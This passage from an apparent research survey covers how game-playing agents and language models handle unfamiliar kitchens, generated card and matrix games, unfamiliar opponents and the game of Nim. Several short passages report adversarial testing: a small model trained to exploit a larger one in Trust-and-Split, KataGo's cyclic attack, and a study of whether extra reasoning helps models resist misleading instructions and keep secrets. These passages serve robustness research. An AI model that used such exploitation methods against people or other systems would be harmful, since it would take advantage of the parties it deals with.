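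A single agent played with copies of itself in these kitchens for 3 billion steps. At 400 steps a game, this is 7.5 million games, so the agent saw at most one in 15 billion of the possible kitchens. Jha and colleagues excluded the exact arrangements of the five standard layouts from its training. The comparison agents each trained for the same number of steps on a single standard layout. They used plain self-play, Fictitious Co-Play with its population of partners, or E3T, which makes the partner's actions partly random and trains a network to predict them.

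The agents trained in generated kitchens had the highest average cross-play score on the five standard layouts, even though they, unlike the other agents, had not practised on those layouts. The agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play and E3T scored zero on 100 new generated kitchens. In this game, training in varied environments prepared agents for unfamiliar partners better than training with a population of partners did.

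In Counter Circuit, two self-play agents trained only in that kitchen played badly together because one had learned to circle the central counter clockwise and the other anticlockwise. The agent trained in many kitchens worked near both pots and all the supplies, and could play with either one. This agrees with Gessler and colleagues' finding that missing states caused most of the failures in the original Overcooked.

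The test kitchens were fairly similar to the training kitchens. All the training kitchens took their walls from the five standard layouts, and the same generator produced the 100 new kitchens, so only the positions of the equipment and cooks were unfamiliar. The advantage was also smaller with partners trained by other methods. Jha and colleagues report that their agents cooperated with these partners about as well as the population-trained agents did.

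Jha and colleagues then recruited 80 people to play with the agents, 40 on Counter Circuit and 40 on Coordination Ring. The agent trained in many kitchens scored significantly higher with people than Fictitious Co-Play did, but lower than E3T, which had trained on those two layouts. People nevertheless rated the many-kitchen agent as the most adaptable, least frustrating and most enjoyable partner, and it collided with them the least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that it may have scored lower than E3T because it adapted to people who were playing poorly. The games lasted 200 steps, and all the participants were fluent English speakers, so the results may not hold for other groups of people.

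Further training could undo some of the benefit. After another 100 million steps of self-play on one standard layout, the agents cooperated better on that layout but did worse in new kitchens.

### Varying kitchens and partners together

Varied environments help less when agents must agree on a convention than when they must handle unfamiliar states. Jha and colleagues also used a small grid game in which two agents earn points by standing on different green squares. Agents trained with randomly placed squares scored 0.93 in cross-play, close to the maximum of 0.955. When the game added a pair of pink squares worth the same number of points, the agents had to agree on a colour as well as on who took which square, and their score fell to 0.40. In this version, agents trained with a partner population scored 0.25, and agents trained with plain self-play scored 0.08.

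Adding partner variety to generated kitchens did not work at first. When Jha and colleagues trained E3T agents in the generated kitchens, the agents' average cross-play score on the standard layouts was 28, compared with 131 for agents trained without the randomised partner. The researchers suspect the combination needed larger networks and longer training.

Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, had more success by training in two stages. They first trained separate self-play agents in generated kitchens and saved each one early, midway and late in training. The three saved versions of six of these agents made a population of 18 partners. They then trained a new agent, the cooperator, with these frozen partners, again in generated kitchens. Its network also learned to predict the next state of the game, which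 depends partly on what the partner does. Removing this prediction clearly lowered cross-play scores.

In a foraging game where two agents must reach the same one of two goals, agents trained only on varied environments did well with familiar partners in new environments. When both the partner and the environment were new, they scored about half as much as agents trained with the combined method. Training on varied environments therefore had not stopped them from forming private conventions. The Overcooked partners had conventions too. In the same situation in Counter Circuit, some carried an onion to the left while others moved up to the pot.

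The combined method also had the highest cross-play scores in Overcooked, both on the standard layouts and in 100 new kitchens. In a study with 73 people, it scored significantly higher than Fictitious Co-Play, three other methods with varied partners, and the method that varied only the kitchens. People rated it more adaptable and less frustrating than the others. But the study did not include E3T, which had outscored the many-kitchen agent when paired with people in Jha and colleagues' study.

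The improvement did not come from an unusually varied population. By Zhang and colleagues' measure of how differently partners act in the same situations, their population scored 0.30 on average across the standard layouts, compared with 0.31 for Fictitious Co-Play and 0.34 for MEP, the method that directly rewards varied actions. The cooperator and its six partners each played 3 billion steps, for a total of 21 billion, seven times as many as one agent trained by self-play. Zhang and colleagues used the generator from the earlier work, so their training kitchens also had the walls of the five standard layouts. They expect the agent's performance to depend on the variety of both the generated kitchens and the partner population.

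## Language models tested in games they have not seen

The agents trained in generated kitchens learned about cooking only from practice. By contrast, developers train *large language models*, the programs behind chatbots, first to predict the next word in a very large and varied body of text, then on tasks such as mathematics and programming. Such a model might read the rules of a game and work out what to do in a rare strategic situation, even one it had never practised. Its training would then cover the game only loosely, perhaps with no similar positions but with many arguments about bluffing, probability and other people's motives.

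Famous games such as poker, rock-paper-scissors and the Prisoner's Dilemma are a poor test of this idea because their solutions appear throughout the text that models learn from. A model that answers correctly may simply remember the answer, a problem called *contamination*. Researchers can avoid it by having a program generate games with randomly chosen rules, since such games have almost certainly never appeared in print. General knowledge of betting or bluffing can still carry over to a new game, and researchers use these tests to find out whether it does.

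### Fifty generated betting games

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator of two-player, zero-sum card games with hidden cards. The generator randomly chooses the deck, hand size, betting order and special rules that apply only in some circumstances. In one game, each player holds three cards from an eight-card deck. Between bets, a player may peek at one of the opponent's cards, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. At the end, a pair of jacks adds three points to a hand and each king subtracts three.

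From 2,000 acceptable games, the researchers picked the 50 that differed most from one another. Nine language models played a tournament in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Each match was a single deal, and the models had no memory of earlier deals or information about who their opponent was. Each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so that neither benefited from better cards. The final data contain 40,412 matches.

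The table shows the strength of seven of the twelve models. A difference of 1 means that the stronger model finishes a deal one chip further ahead of its opponent on average.

| Model | All 50 games | Eight hardest games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +1.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +1.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +1.28 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +1.10 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.26 |
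| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −1.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −4.05 |

The order among the top models is uncertain, but the gap between the top and bottom models is large, at 3.3 chips on the full set of games and 5.6 on the hardest games. Part of the increase reflects higher stakes. After adjusting for stakes, the gap is 1.35 times as wide on the hardest games as on the full set.

The leading models do not seem to win by recognising poker. Shadarevian and colleagues measured how far each game was from two standard small versions of poker, and this distance did not predict how closely the game's results followed the overall ranking. They also tested ten of the models on six other new games, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The ranking was almost the same, with a correlation of 0.95, where 1 would mean an identical order. The same models therefore lead in several kinds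 of unfamiliar games, though this does not show that any of them plays those games well.

### What breaking even against equilibrium play means

Shadarevian and colleagues could measure the absolute quality of play in the 27 games small enough to solve. Ten models played 1,080 matches against the equilibrium policy. The five most capable models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips a deal with a margin of error of about a quarter of a chip. The three weakest lost an average of 0.88 chips a deal.

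The researchers also scored 66,306 decisions from the tournament in 24 of the solved games. A decision has zero regret if no other choice would earn more, assuming both players follow the equilibrium for the rest of the deal. GPT-6 Astra made a zero-regret choice 99.1% of the time. Most other frontier models did so 87% to 95% of the time on the hardest games scored.

This is strong evidence that a language model can play well in a game it has never practised. But a predictable player can also meet this standard. In rock-paper-scissors, always playing rock breaks even against equilibrium play, with zero regret, but loses every game to an opponent who always plays paper. A match against the equilibrium can show whether a model makes mistakes that lose chips to an opponent that plays perfectly but doesn't adapt, but not how much the model would lose to an opponent that had studied it.

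Shadarevian and colleagues tested part of this by giving each model the same prompt ten times in situations where the equilibrium requires a random choice. None of the models randomized as the equilibrium does, and GPT-6 Astra changed its answer in only 9% of these situations. The researchers calculated that if a model played perfectly everywhere else, an opponent could exploit this predictability to gain only 0.02 chips a deal against GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 against the weakest models. One likely reason the gain is small is that hidden cards make a player hard to read even if she always plays the same hand in the same way. The calculation leaves out what an opponent could gain by exploiting predictable choices together with other mistakes.

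In one of the 50 games, a model reasoned about the equilibrium and still lost chips. The game has three cards, and both players know who holds the queen, so the other player must hold the king or the jack. In equilibrium, that player always bets with the king and bluffs with the jack nine times in 13, and the player with the queen does equally well by calling or folding. GPT-6 Astra worked this out, but it lost six chips each time it bluffed against Llama 3.3, which always called. It could not learn from a single deal that its opponent never folded.

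The tests are also limited to two-player games in which random play lasts no more than ten moves per player on average. The 23 unsolved games include most of the hardest, and the researchers could score decisions in only two of the 16 hardest. Nobody trained an attacker against the models.

### Anonymous tables of payoffs

A second set of generated games gave much worse results. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (Nie, Luo and colleagues, 2026) used one-step zero-sum games, generated as square tables of random whole numbers with no names or story. The model had to state an equilibrium strategy for both players. Each answer's score was the sum of what the two players could still gain by switching strategies, divided by twice the range of the payoffs. A game counted as a success if the best of the model's four answers scored below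 0.10.

The table shows success rates on 50 games of each size. The unmodified model is Qwen3.5-9B, which has about nine billion parameters. The simple rule picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The fine-tuned model is the same model after further training on 2×2 and 3×3 games with solutions provided.

| Method | 2×2 | 3×3 | 5×5 | 7×7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 34% | 18% | 2% | 0% |
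| Unmodified model, shown three solved examples | 10% | 2% | 0% | not tested |
| Simple rule | 72% | 74% | 28% | 10% |
| Fine-tuned model, best of four answers | 100% | 97% | 61% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned model, first answer only | 100% | 84% | 33% | 12% |

The unmodified model answered textbook games perfectly but failed on anonymous ones, which is a good illustration of contamination. However, the results are weak evidence about frontier models. The strength of the models, the prompting and the form of the games all differed from those in the betting-game tests, and these differences could explain the low scores.

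Model strength probably matters a lot, since Nie and colleagues tested no frontier model and weaker models also did badly in the betting games. Prompting matters too. Nie and colleagues' instructions allowed only the answer, in a fixed data format, with no written working. Under these instructions, the larger Qwen3-32B produced a usable answer only 8% of the time, and Nie and colleagues do not treat its score as a measure of reasoning. In the betting games, models could reason before each move, and more room to reason raised their average winnings in all four model families tested, although the gain was statistically significant in only one.

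The second test, which uses matrix games, is also stricter because of the form of the games. In the betting games, a player chose one move at a time, and any best response counted as correct. Under that rule, "always heads" would score perfectly in matching pennies. In the matrix test, a model that gave "always heads" for both players would score 0.5, far above the 0.10 limit, because the player who wants the coins to differ could gain two points by switching.

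The two studies have no model in common, so comparing them cannot show how much each difference contributes. Another experiment suggests that the unfamiliar numbers were not the main obstacle, at least in the smallest games. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) let models write out their reasoning about a 2×2 game with neutral letters for the options. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B computed the equilibrium correctly in every sampled reply. This could be because they are about three times the size of Qwen3.5-9B or because they could write out their reasoning.

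The fine-tuning results are more relevant to coverage. The model was trained on games no larger than 3×3, yet it solved 61% of 5×5 games, and reordering the rows and columns barely affected the quality of its answers. It had apparently learned something like a general method. However, it solved about 1% of random 12×12 games. Nie and colleagues also hid 3×3 games inside 12×12 tables by adding options that a sensible player would rule out, and the model solved 95% of these. When they surrounded the 3×3 game with random numbers, it solved 6%. The model had therefore learned to ignore bad options in large tables, but not to solve games that were complicated throughout. Training on somewhat larger games improved its results on 7×7 games but not on 12×12 games.

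Standard software solves all of these games exactly. A model that could run such software would avoid the problem as long as the game was small and its payoffs were known.

### Computing a random choice and making one

Equilibrium play often requires unpredictability. Foster used a variant of matching pennies to test separately whether models choose the right probabilities and whether they can play according to them. In the version below, each cell gives Row's prize and then Column's, in multiples of a base prize.

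| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | 8, 1 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays Bottom | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time, because Column then averages 1.5 whichever side she picks. Column plays Left one time in eight, so Row averages 1.875 either way. The prize of 8 tempts Row to play Top much more often. If Row always plays Top, Column can always play Right and earn 2 instead of 1.5, while Row's earnings fall to 1.

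Foster tested three models that anyone can download (Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning) and three commercial ones (Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash). When they reasoned before answering, each of the six played Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time in this game. In an earlier experiment, 96% of human subjects played Top.

Many models computed the correct equilibrium probabilities but then argued for a single action. In one reply, Gemma 4 concluded that it should flip a coin, then wrote, "But since I have to pick one," and chose Top. Choosing one action is reasonable in an isolated decision, because either action is a best response to an equilibrium opponent. But if every copy of the model reasons the same way, anyone who knows which model they are facing can predict its move.

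Foster then removed the opponent and told the models which probabilities to use. When one option was more likely than the other, GPT-6 Luna chose the less likely one in only 6 of 960 replies, when about 166 would have been correct. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 never chose it. Showing the models their earlier choices did not solve the problem. At equal probabilities, for example, most models switched between the options too regularly.

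With a tool that supplied random numbers, all six models followed the stated probabilities closely, but they did not always use it in the game. Gemma 4 used it in 98% of decisions when the game was symmetric but in only 7% when Row's prize was larger. Foster estimates that even when the models had the tool, an opponent who learned from half of a model's replies could have earned 4% to 14% more than her equilibrium payoff against four of the six. He found no reliable gain against Haiku or Luna.

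Predictable play therefore led to much larger losses here than in the betting games. Matching pennies has no hidden cards to mask a player's habits, and the whole game is one decision that should be random. Unfamiliar situations also explain little of this weakness, since the models failed even with exact instructions on what to do.

### Information that does not reach the move

A model can also infer something useful about its opponent and fail to act on it. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tests Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B for this failure. The models played repeated two-option games, a three-player version of Kuhn poker with 20 cards, and The Chameleon, in which players give one-word clues to a secret word and try to identify the one player who does not know it.

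In each game, the models did not know an important fact, such as an opponent's card or usual strategy. The researchers asked the models to guess it. They also trained a *linear probe*, a simple statistical tool, to predict the hidden fact from the model's internal activity just before it chose a move. The probe was more accurate than the model's stated guess in four of five tests. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a different method to read the internal activity.

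These internal estimates became less accurate when the model had to combine several steps of inference, and they gave too much weight to the first and most recent rounds. Over long interactions, they drifted from what correct probabilistic updating would give.

The models failed more seriously when they had to act. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that choosing the best action given the decoded estimates would have improved the payoff in about 95% of games. Changing the models' internal activity to represent a different belief only weakly affected their moves, and writing the decoded estimate into the prompt did not consistently improve their play.

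The probe was trained on the true answers, so it shows what information the model's activity contains, but the model may be unable to use that information. In the repeated games, the prompt also allowed only a single-letter answer with no explanation. Models that reason at length before acting might close part of the gap. The finding still matters for coverage because a model may correctly identify a situation and still play it badly. Showing the model more kinds of situations would not necessarily improve how it acts on its beliefs.

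### Unfamiliar environments with no opponent

Frontier models have also improved rapidly in unfamiliar environments that contain no other player. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. People with no prior experience solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The scoring formula divides the number of actions a skilled first-time human player takes by the number the model takes, then squares the result. A model that needs 100 actions where the person needed 10 gets 1%, so a score is not the percentage of games solved.

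When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, no frontier model scored above 1%. On 3 September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisation's Standard *harness*, the software that connects a model to the games and controls what it can carry forward from one step to the next. In late October, EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the same model scored 99.9% with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, a harness change had also raised an earlier OpenAI model's score from 7.8% to 38.3%, by letting it keep its reasoning between steps and summarise old material instead of losing it.

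These scores are good evidence that models can now handle new situations by exploring and reasoning, but weaker evidence that they can do so without related practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the benchmark's format became public and could have trained it on similar puzzles, although there is no evidence that it did. Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, far above earlier models. Its improvement was much smaller on a private set of puzzle games, and it did worse than its predecessor when one game combined rules in a less familiar way.

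ARC-AGI-3 also provides no evidence about strategic robustness, because its puzzles do not adapt to a model's weaknesses and no opponent looks for a line of play that confuses it.

### From average strength to the worst case

GENSTRAT provides good evidence that a model's average strength on fresh games predicts how it will do on another game from the same generator against similar opponents. The researchers used each model's earlier results to predict its strength on ten further games before any matches on them were played. The predicted and observed rankings had a correlation of 0.96. The researchers also checked whether a model's strength jumped unpredictably between games with similar characteristics. These jumps were small for the frontier models tested in April and May, but about three times as large or more for Llama 3.3.

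These averages do not limit how badly a model can do in the worst case. In ordinary play, 0.9% of GPT-6 Astra's decisions were costly, but as the earlier example of policy A shows, a low rate offers little protection if an opponent can steer the game towards such decisions. KataGo, too, had an excellent record against ordinary opponents when researchers found the cyclic attack. Short games may also hide such weaknesses. GPT-6 Astra made fewer than three decisions per deal in the tournament, whereas a cyclic attack in Go takes dozens of moves to set up and works only on larger boards.

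Even the average can be unreliable in an individual game. In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026), four models played 48 randomly generated games with neutral labels. Repeated runs usually gave similar distances from equilibrium, but the distances varied considerably in about one in six model-game pairs.

Training an attacker against a particular model is a more direct test. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this kind of test in Trust-and-Split, a game in which players can cooperate or take advantage of each other. The attacker was a seven-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, and its frozen opponent was GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. The attacker did badly at first, but after about 50 training steps it began to exploit the larger model, and its advantage kept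 growing. A similar attack worked against GPT-5 nano. The approach failed against an agent trained to return cooperation and punish its absence, and the attacker learned to cooperate instead.

The two models that lost were not frontier models using their full reasoning, and Trust-and-Split is not zero-sum, so the attacker's gains do not measure exploitability as defined for Go or poker. Still, as in the attacks on KataGo, a much smaller network learned to beat a larger one by playing against it repeatedly.

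Researchers could measure the worst case exactly in GENSTRAT's smaller games. They would have to ask a model for its move several times in every possible situation, to estimate how it randomizes, and then compute the best response to the resulting policy. Shadarevian and colleagues have computed exact best responses to simple strategy programs in five of the solved games. The 23 unsolved games are too large for this, so a trained attacker would have to search for the model's weaknesses, and its winnings would again give only a lower bound on the model's worst-case loss.

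## Adapting to a co-player during play

In the betting games of the previous section, a model that bluffed against an opponent who always called could not learn the opponent's habit from a single deal. Over a longer interaction, an agent can learn about its co-player from the moves so far and change its own play while its weights stay fixed, which is called *in-context adaptation*. If this works with co-players who were absent from training, developers do not have to train the agent with every policy it may meet, only with enough of them to teach it how to find out whom it is facing.

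### Inferring a policy from the history

Suppose an agent plays a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. Its co-player is equally likely to be a copier, who repeats the agent's previous move, or a coin-flipper, who cooperates half the time whatever the agent does. Each time the co-player's move matches the agent's previous one, the odds in favour of the copier double, so they reach 32 to 1 after five matches in a row. A single mismatch rules out the copier. The best response to a copier is to keep cooperating, which earns 1 point a round. The best response to a coin-flipper is to defect, which on average also earns 1 point a round, while cooperating earns 0.

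A neural network does not need to calculate these odds explicitly. It receives the history of the match as input, and training rewards any use of the history that earns more points.

Adapting during play can greatly reduce the coverage an agent needs in training. Five numbers describe every co-player who looks back only one round: the chance of cooperating in the first round and after each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. Even with each number rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 161,051 such policies, and an agent that can estimate the five numbers doesn't need to have met them all in training. But a co-player who looks back five rounds can respond differently to 4^5, or 1,024, histories, and a match of 100 rounds is too short to test them all. The agent then has to rely on the co-player resembling those it met in training. Testing also has a drawback, because the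 agent has to betray a co-player to find out how she reacts to betrayal.

### Weak poker players, familiar and new

In *AlphaExploitem*, Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) tested whether adaptation extends to opponents missing from training. Their poker agent plays many hands against the same opponent. One part of its network summarizes each finished hand, another reads the series of summaries, and separate parts handle the current hand. The agent trained against strong earlier versions of itself, a store of other past versions, and a fixed set of hand-written weak players, such as one who nearly always raises and one who nearly always folds.

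The researchers used Kuhn poker, with seven weak players in training and seven new ones in the test, and Leduc poker, with eight weak players in training and twelve new ones in the test. The table gives average winnings in chips per hand. The last column averages the most that anyone could win from each opponent.

| Game and opponents | Equilibrium play | Agent, earlier hands hidden | Agent, earlier hands visible | Best response |
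|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, training opponents | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Leduc, training opponents | 0.41 | 0.54 | 1.10 | 1.53 |
| Leduc, new opponents | 0.53 | 0.52 | 1.16 | 1.92 |

When the researchers hid the earlier hands from the same trained network, its winnings fell by half or more. Much of its success therefore came from learning about the opponent. In Leduc it won slightly more from new opponents than from familiar ones, which Murgoci and colleagues take as a sign that it had learned to recognise general types of player. However, the new opponents also made mistakes that lost them more, and the agent won only 60% of the possible amount from them, compared with 72% from the training opponents. In Kuhn poker, the share fell from over 90% with training opponents to about half with new ones. Adaptation therefore carried over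 to unfamiliar opponents, but less completely than the raw winnings suggest.

The games are also much smaller than full-size poker. A player faces 12 different decisions in Kuhn poker and no more than a few hundred in Leduc. Several of the new opponents were softened or recombined versions of the training ones, and none of them learned. Murgoci and colleagues expect that a suitable set of weak players would be harder to write for a larger game. In Leduc, the agent nearly broke even against an equilibrium opponent, but that opponent does not try to mislead it. A cleverer one could play badly when little is at stake to provoke a response, then exploit that response when more is at stake.

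### How varied co-players produce adaptation

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents in 100-round matches of the Prisoner's Dilemma above. Half of an agent's matches were against another learning agent, and half were against a simple policy that responded only to the previous round, with its five probabilities drawn at random. The agents weren't told which kind of co-player they faced.

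Each agent was a small network that updated an internal summary of the match after every round. The researchers trained agents with a standard reinforcement-learning method and with a second method, in which the network learned to predict how matches continue, simulated 15 rounds ahead after each possible move, and shifted its play towards the moves that did better in the simulations. With both methods, the learning agents came to cooperate with one another. Agents that each pursue their own reward often end up defecting in this game, so the researchers removed parts of the training to find out why these agents cooperated.

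They first removed the simple policies, so learning agents met only each other, and the agents collapsed into mutual defection. They then restored the simple policies but told each agent at the start of a match whom it was facing, by giving it the simple policy's probabilities or a signal that the co-player was a learner. The agents again collapsed into mutual defection.

Weis and colleagues conclude that the agents cooperated only when they had to infer who their co-player was. An agent has little reason to learn to do this if its co-players don't vary. If co-players are labeled, it can respond well to each simple policy and still always defect against other learners. Without labels, it has to approach every co-player in the same way, by watching how they respond and adjusting.

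Adaptation therefore came from broad coverage. Adaptation reduced the number of co-players that training had to include, but training still had to sample the whole family of simple policies. That was easy here because the family has only five dimensions. The experiment does not show how varied the training co-players would need to be for an agent to learn to adapt to negotiators or StarCraft players, whose policies nobody can describe with a few numbers.

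### Extorting an agent that adapts

Adapting during play can also expose an agent to exploitation. The researchers trained an agent only against simple policies until it could find a good response to each within a match, then froze its weights. A new agent trained only against this one learned to *extort* it, meaning it made the frozen agent cooperate on unfair terms.

For example, suppose an extorter never cooperates after the other player defects, and cooperates 60% of the time after the other player cooperates. Each time the adaptive agent cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points on average in the next round. Its best response is to cooperate every time, which earns it 0.2 points a round and the extorter 1.4. If both always cooperated, each would earn 1 point a round. In the experiments, the new agents averaged about 0.9 with the prediction-based method and 1.25 with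 the standard one.

This weakness differs from KataGo's misjudgement of rings because accepting these terms is the right response to a co-player whose policy is fixed. The agent loses because its co-player chose that policy knowing how the agent would respond. An agent that refused unfair terms would earn less against a fixed co-player, but it could lead a learning co-player to offer better terms. Policy regret includes the loss from missing those better terms.

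Some of the damage may also have come from ordinary errors. With the standard method, the extorter played in an irregular pattern, which Weis and colleagues interpret as a complex attack on that particular opponent. If they are right, this is closer to what happened in Go.

Extortion also explains how cooperation arose. When the researchers trained two extorters against each other, each made the other more cooperative during matches, and training then reinforced the change. Pairs trained with the prediction-based method settled on cooperation, while those trained with the standard method moved towards it at first, but some later returned to defection, depending on the random seed.

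Cooperation emerged while both sides were still learning. An agent released with fixed weights is in the same position as the frozen agent. The extorted agent had trained only with simple policies, so an agent trained with the full mixture might resist extortion better. The language-model agent described in the previous section, which was trained to return cooperation and punish a lack of it, did withstand such an attacker.

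### Language models that have to infer an opponent

Language models can learn from examples in their input, so they might adapt to opponents without special training. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) tested this in *Beyond Successful Play* with a repeated game of hide-and-seek. Both players choose one of two places, and the seeker wins if the choices match. Some of the opponents were programs that learn to predict the other player's next move, so the researchers could calculate exactly what each program predicted at any point.

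Over 54 decisions, GPT-5.4 chose the better option 66.7% of the time when it had to estimate the program's expectation itself, and 96.3% of the time when it was given the true expectation. In a separate test, its own estimates were less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. The model was much better at using information about its opponent than at extracting it from the history. The 54 decisions came from only six matches, and results from a game with two options may not generalize well to more complex games.

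Xie and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, to forecast the programs' moves from the history and a description of the program. When they withheld the description, the model's error more than quadrupled. Further training with the description missing from half the examples cut this error by about a third compared with the same amount of training that always included it, although forecasts for the simplest of the learning programs got worse. As in the Prisoner's Dilemma experiments, a model that always received the answer during training could do well without learning to infer it.

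Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, found a similar lack of adaptation in negotiation. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash bargained over a price 20 times in a row with the full history available, and in most pairings their results were much the same in the last five negotiations as in the first five. The paper also proves that no single policy is best against every opponent in its games, so no fixed policy removes the need to adapt.

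Their remedy uses a second model, which reads the history and imitates the opponent. The negotiating model drafts five moves, simulates the rest of the negotiation against the imitation for each, and makes the move with the best result. This method gave the most consistent gains, whereas letting a model think for longer sometimes gave worse results than the unmodified model. The imitation must be fairly accurate. If its probabilities are off by 5% at each of five turns by the opponent, the simulated value of a plan can be wrong by up to a quarter of the range of possible rewards. An opponent unlike anyone the imitating model has read about would presumably produce larger errors.

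### More reasoning in unfamiliar cases

Longer reasoning might still help when the situation is unfamiliar rather than the person. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, proposed that extra computation at the time of use makes a model more robust to a difficult input to the extent that its training data contained the input's components. The input as a whole may be new, as long as the model can combine those components.

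One experiment tested this on three related models that read images, using pictures subtly altered to cause mistakes. One model had no training on altered pictures, one had light training and one had heavy training. Each classified 200 pictures, once with an immediate answer and once after writing out its reasoning.

| Training on altered pictures | Gain from reasoning, ordinary pictures | Altered pictures, immediate answer | Altered pictures, with reasoning |
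|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| Light | 9.5 points | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Heavy | 10.5 points | 62.0% | 73.0% |

The gain on altered pictures was 6.5 points for the first model and 9.5 and 11 for the others, which fits the hypothesis. But these gains amount to 13, 19 and 22 pictures, so the differences between them could easily be due to chance. In a second test, the extra computation went to repeating a protective instruction up to five times, and the result was clearer. With strongly altered pictures, the repetition raised the number of steps an automated attack needed from 6.2 to 7.4 for the model with no special training and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the one with heavy training. With smaller alterations, which stay closer to ordinary pictures, the lightly trained model benefited more too.

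The researchers inferred closeness to the training data from the amount of special training and the size of the alterations, rather than measuring it directly. Heavy training may also have changed the models in other ways.

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) report mixed evidence from text in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* They gave twelve openly available models between 100 and 16,000 tokens (pieces of words) of reasoning. More reasoning generally helped the models, most of which had no special safety training, to ignore misleading instructions and keep secrets. This is consistent with McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis, since such attacks consist of ordinary words, but it is weak support because the hypothesis explains the result only afterwards. Extra reasoning made almost no difference to whether models refused harmful requests, which also consist of ordinary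 words. Wu and colleagues suggest that these requests are more ambiguous, so factors other than closeness probably matter.

The benefit reversed when outsiders could read the reasoning, because longer reasoning had more chances to reveal something the final answer left out. An opponent in a competitive game may likewise learn an agent's plan by reading its reasoning.

If the hypothesis is right, reasoning extends what training has covered but cannot replace it. The hide-and-seek results bear on this only indirectly. Xie and colleagues found that more reasoning did not consistently help the openly available models they tested, but they did not vary how closely the opponents resembled anything in the models' training. A direct test would need to vary the amount of reasoning and the familiarity of the opponent separately.

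## Teaching a rule compared with adding more cases

If reasoning can only combine parts that a model met in training, it matters whether the training taught general rules or a large collection of separate answers. The argument for teaching rules starts from three premises:

- An agent may meet far more situations than any training set can contain.
- Two situations that look almost the same can need different answers.
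- An opponent can choose which situation the agent meets.

An agent trained on cases will get some unfamiliar ones wrong, and an opponent can steer it into those. Adding cases only makes the opponent search longer for one the agent gets wrong, whereas a general principle covers every case.

AlphaZero plays superbly in positions it has never seen, so a vast number of possible positions is not a problem in itself. It becomes one only if similar positions often need different answers, which depends on the game. Zhou and Riis (2022) acknowledge in *Impartial Games* that seeing part of a Go or chess board usually gives some idea of who is winning. In the games they study, hiding a small part of the position can make the rest useless for judging who is winning.

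The claim that opponents choose the situation can also be disputed. It does not apply to cooperative partners, and a strong enough player may be able to keep the game in positions she knows.

The argument also depends on an unlisted assumption, that a network trained on cases can only answer a new case by comparing it with old ones. If varied cases lead the network to learn the rule, adding cases is a way of teaching the rule.

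### Nim, where similar positions mislead

In Nim, two players take turns removing counters from several piles. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single pile. Whoever takes the last counter wins.

The winning strategy uses the *nim-sum*, or binary exclusive-or, of the pile sizes. When the sizes are written in binary, the nim-sum has a 1 in every column that holds an odd number of ones and a 0 in the others. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101 in binary. Only the middle column holds an odd number of ones, so the nim-sum is 010, which is 2.

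A player wins by always leaving a nim-sum of zero. Her opponent must then change exactly one pile, which makes at least one column odd, and she can always find a move that restores zero. An empty table has a nim-sum of zero, so she takes the last counter.

With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the only winning move is to take two counters from the pile of 3, because 1, 4 and 5 have a nim-sum of zero. The table shows what happens when one pile gains or loses a counter.

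| Piles | Nim-sum | Winning moves |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5 | 2 | Take two from the 3 |
| 2, 4, 5 | 3 | Take one from the 2 |
| 4, 4, 5 | 5 | Take all of the 5, or three from either 4 |
| 3, 3, 5 | 5 | Take all of the 5 |
| 3, 5, 5 | 3 | Take all of the 3 |
| 3, 4, 4 | 3 | Take all of the 3 |
| 3, 4, 6 | 1 | Take one from the 3 |

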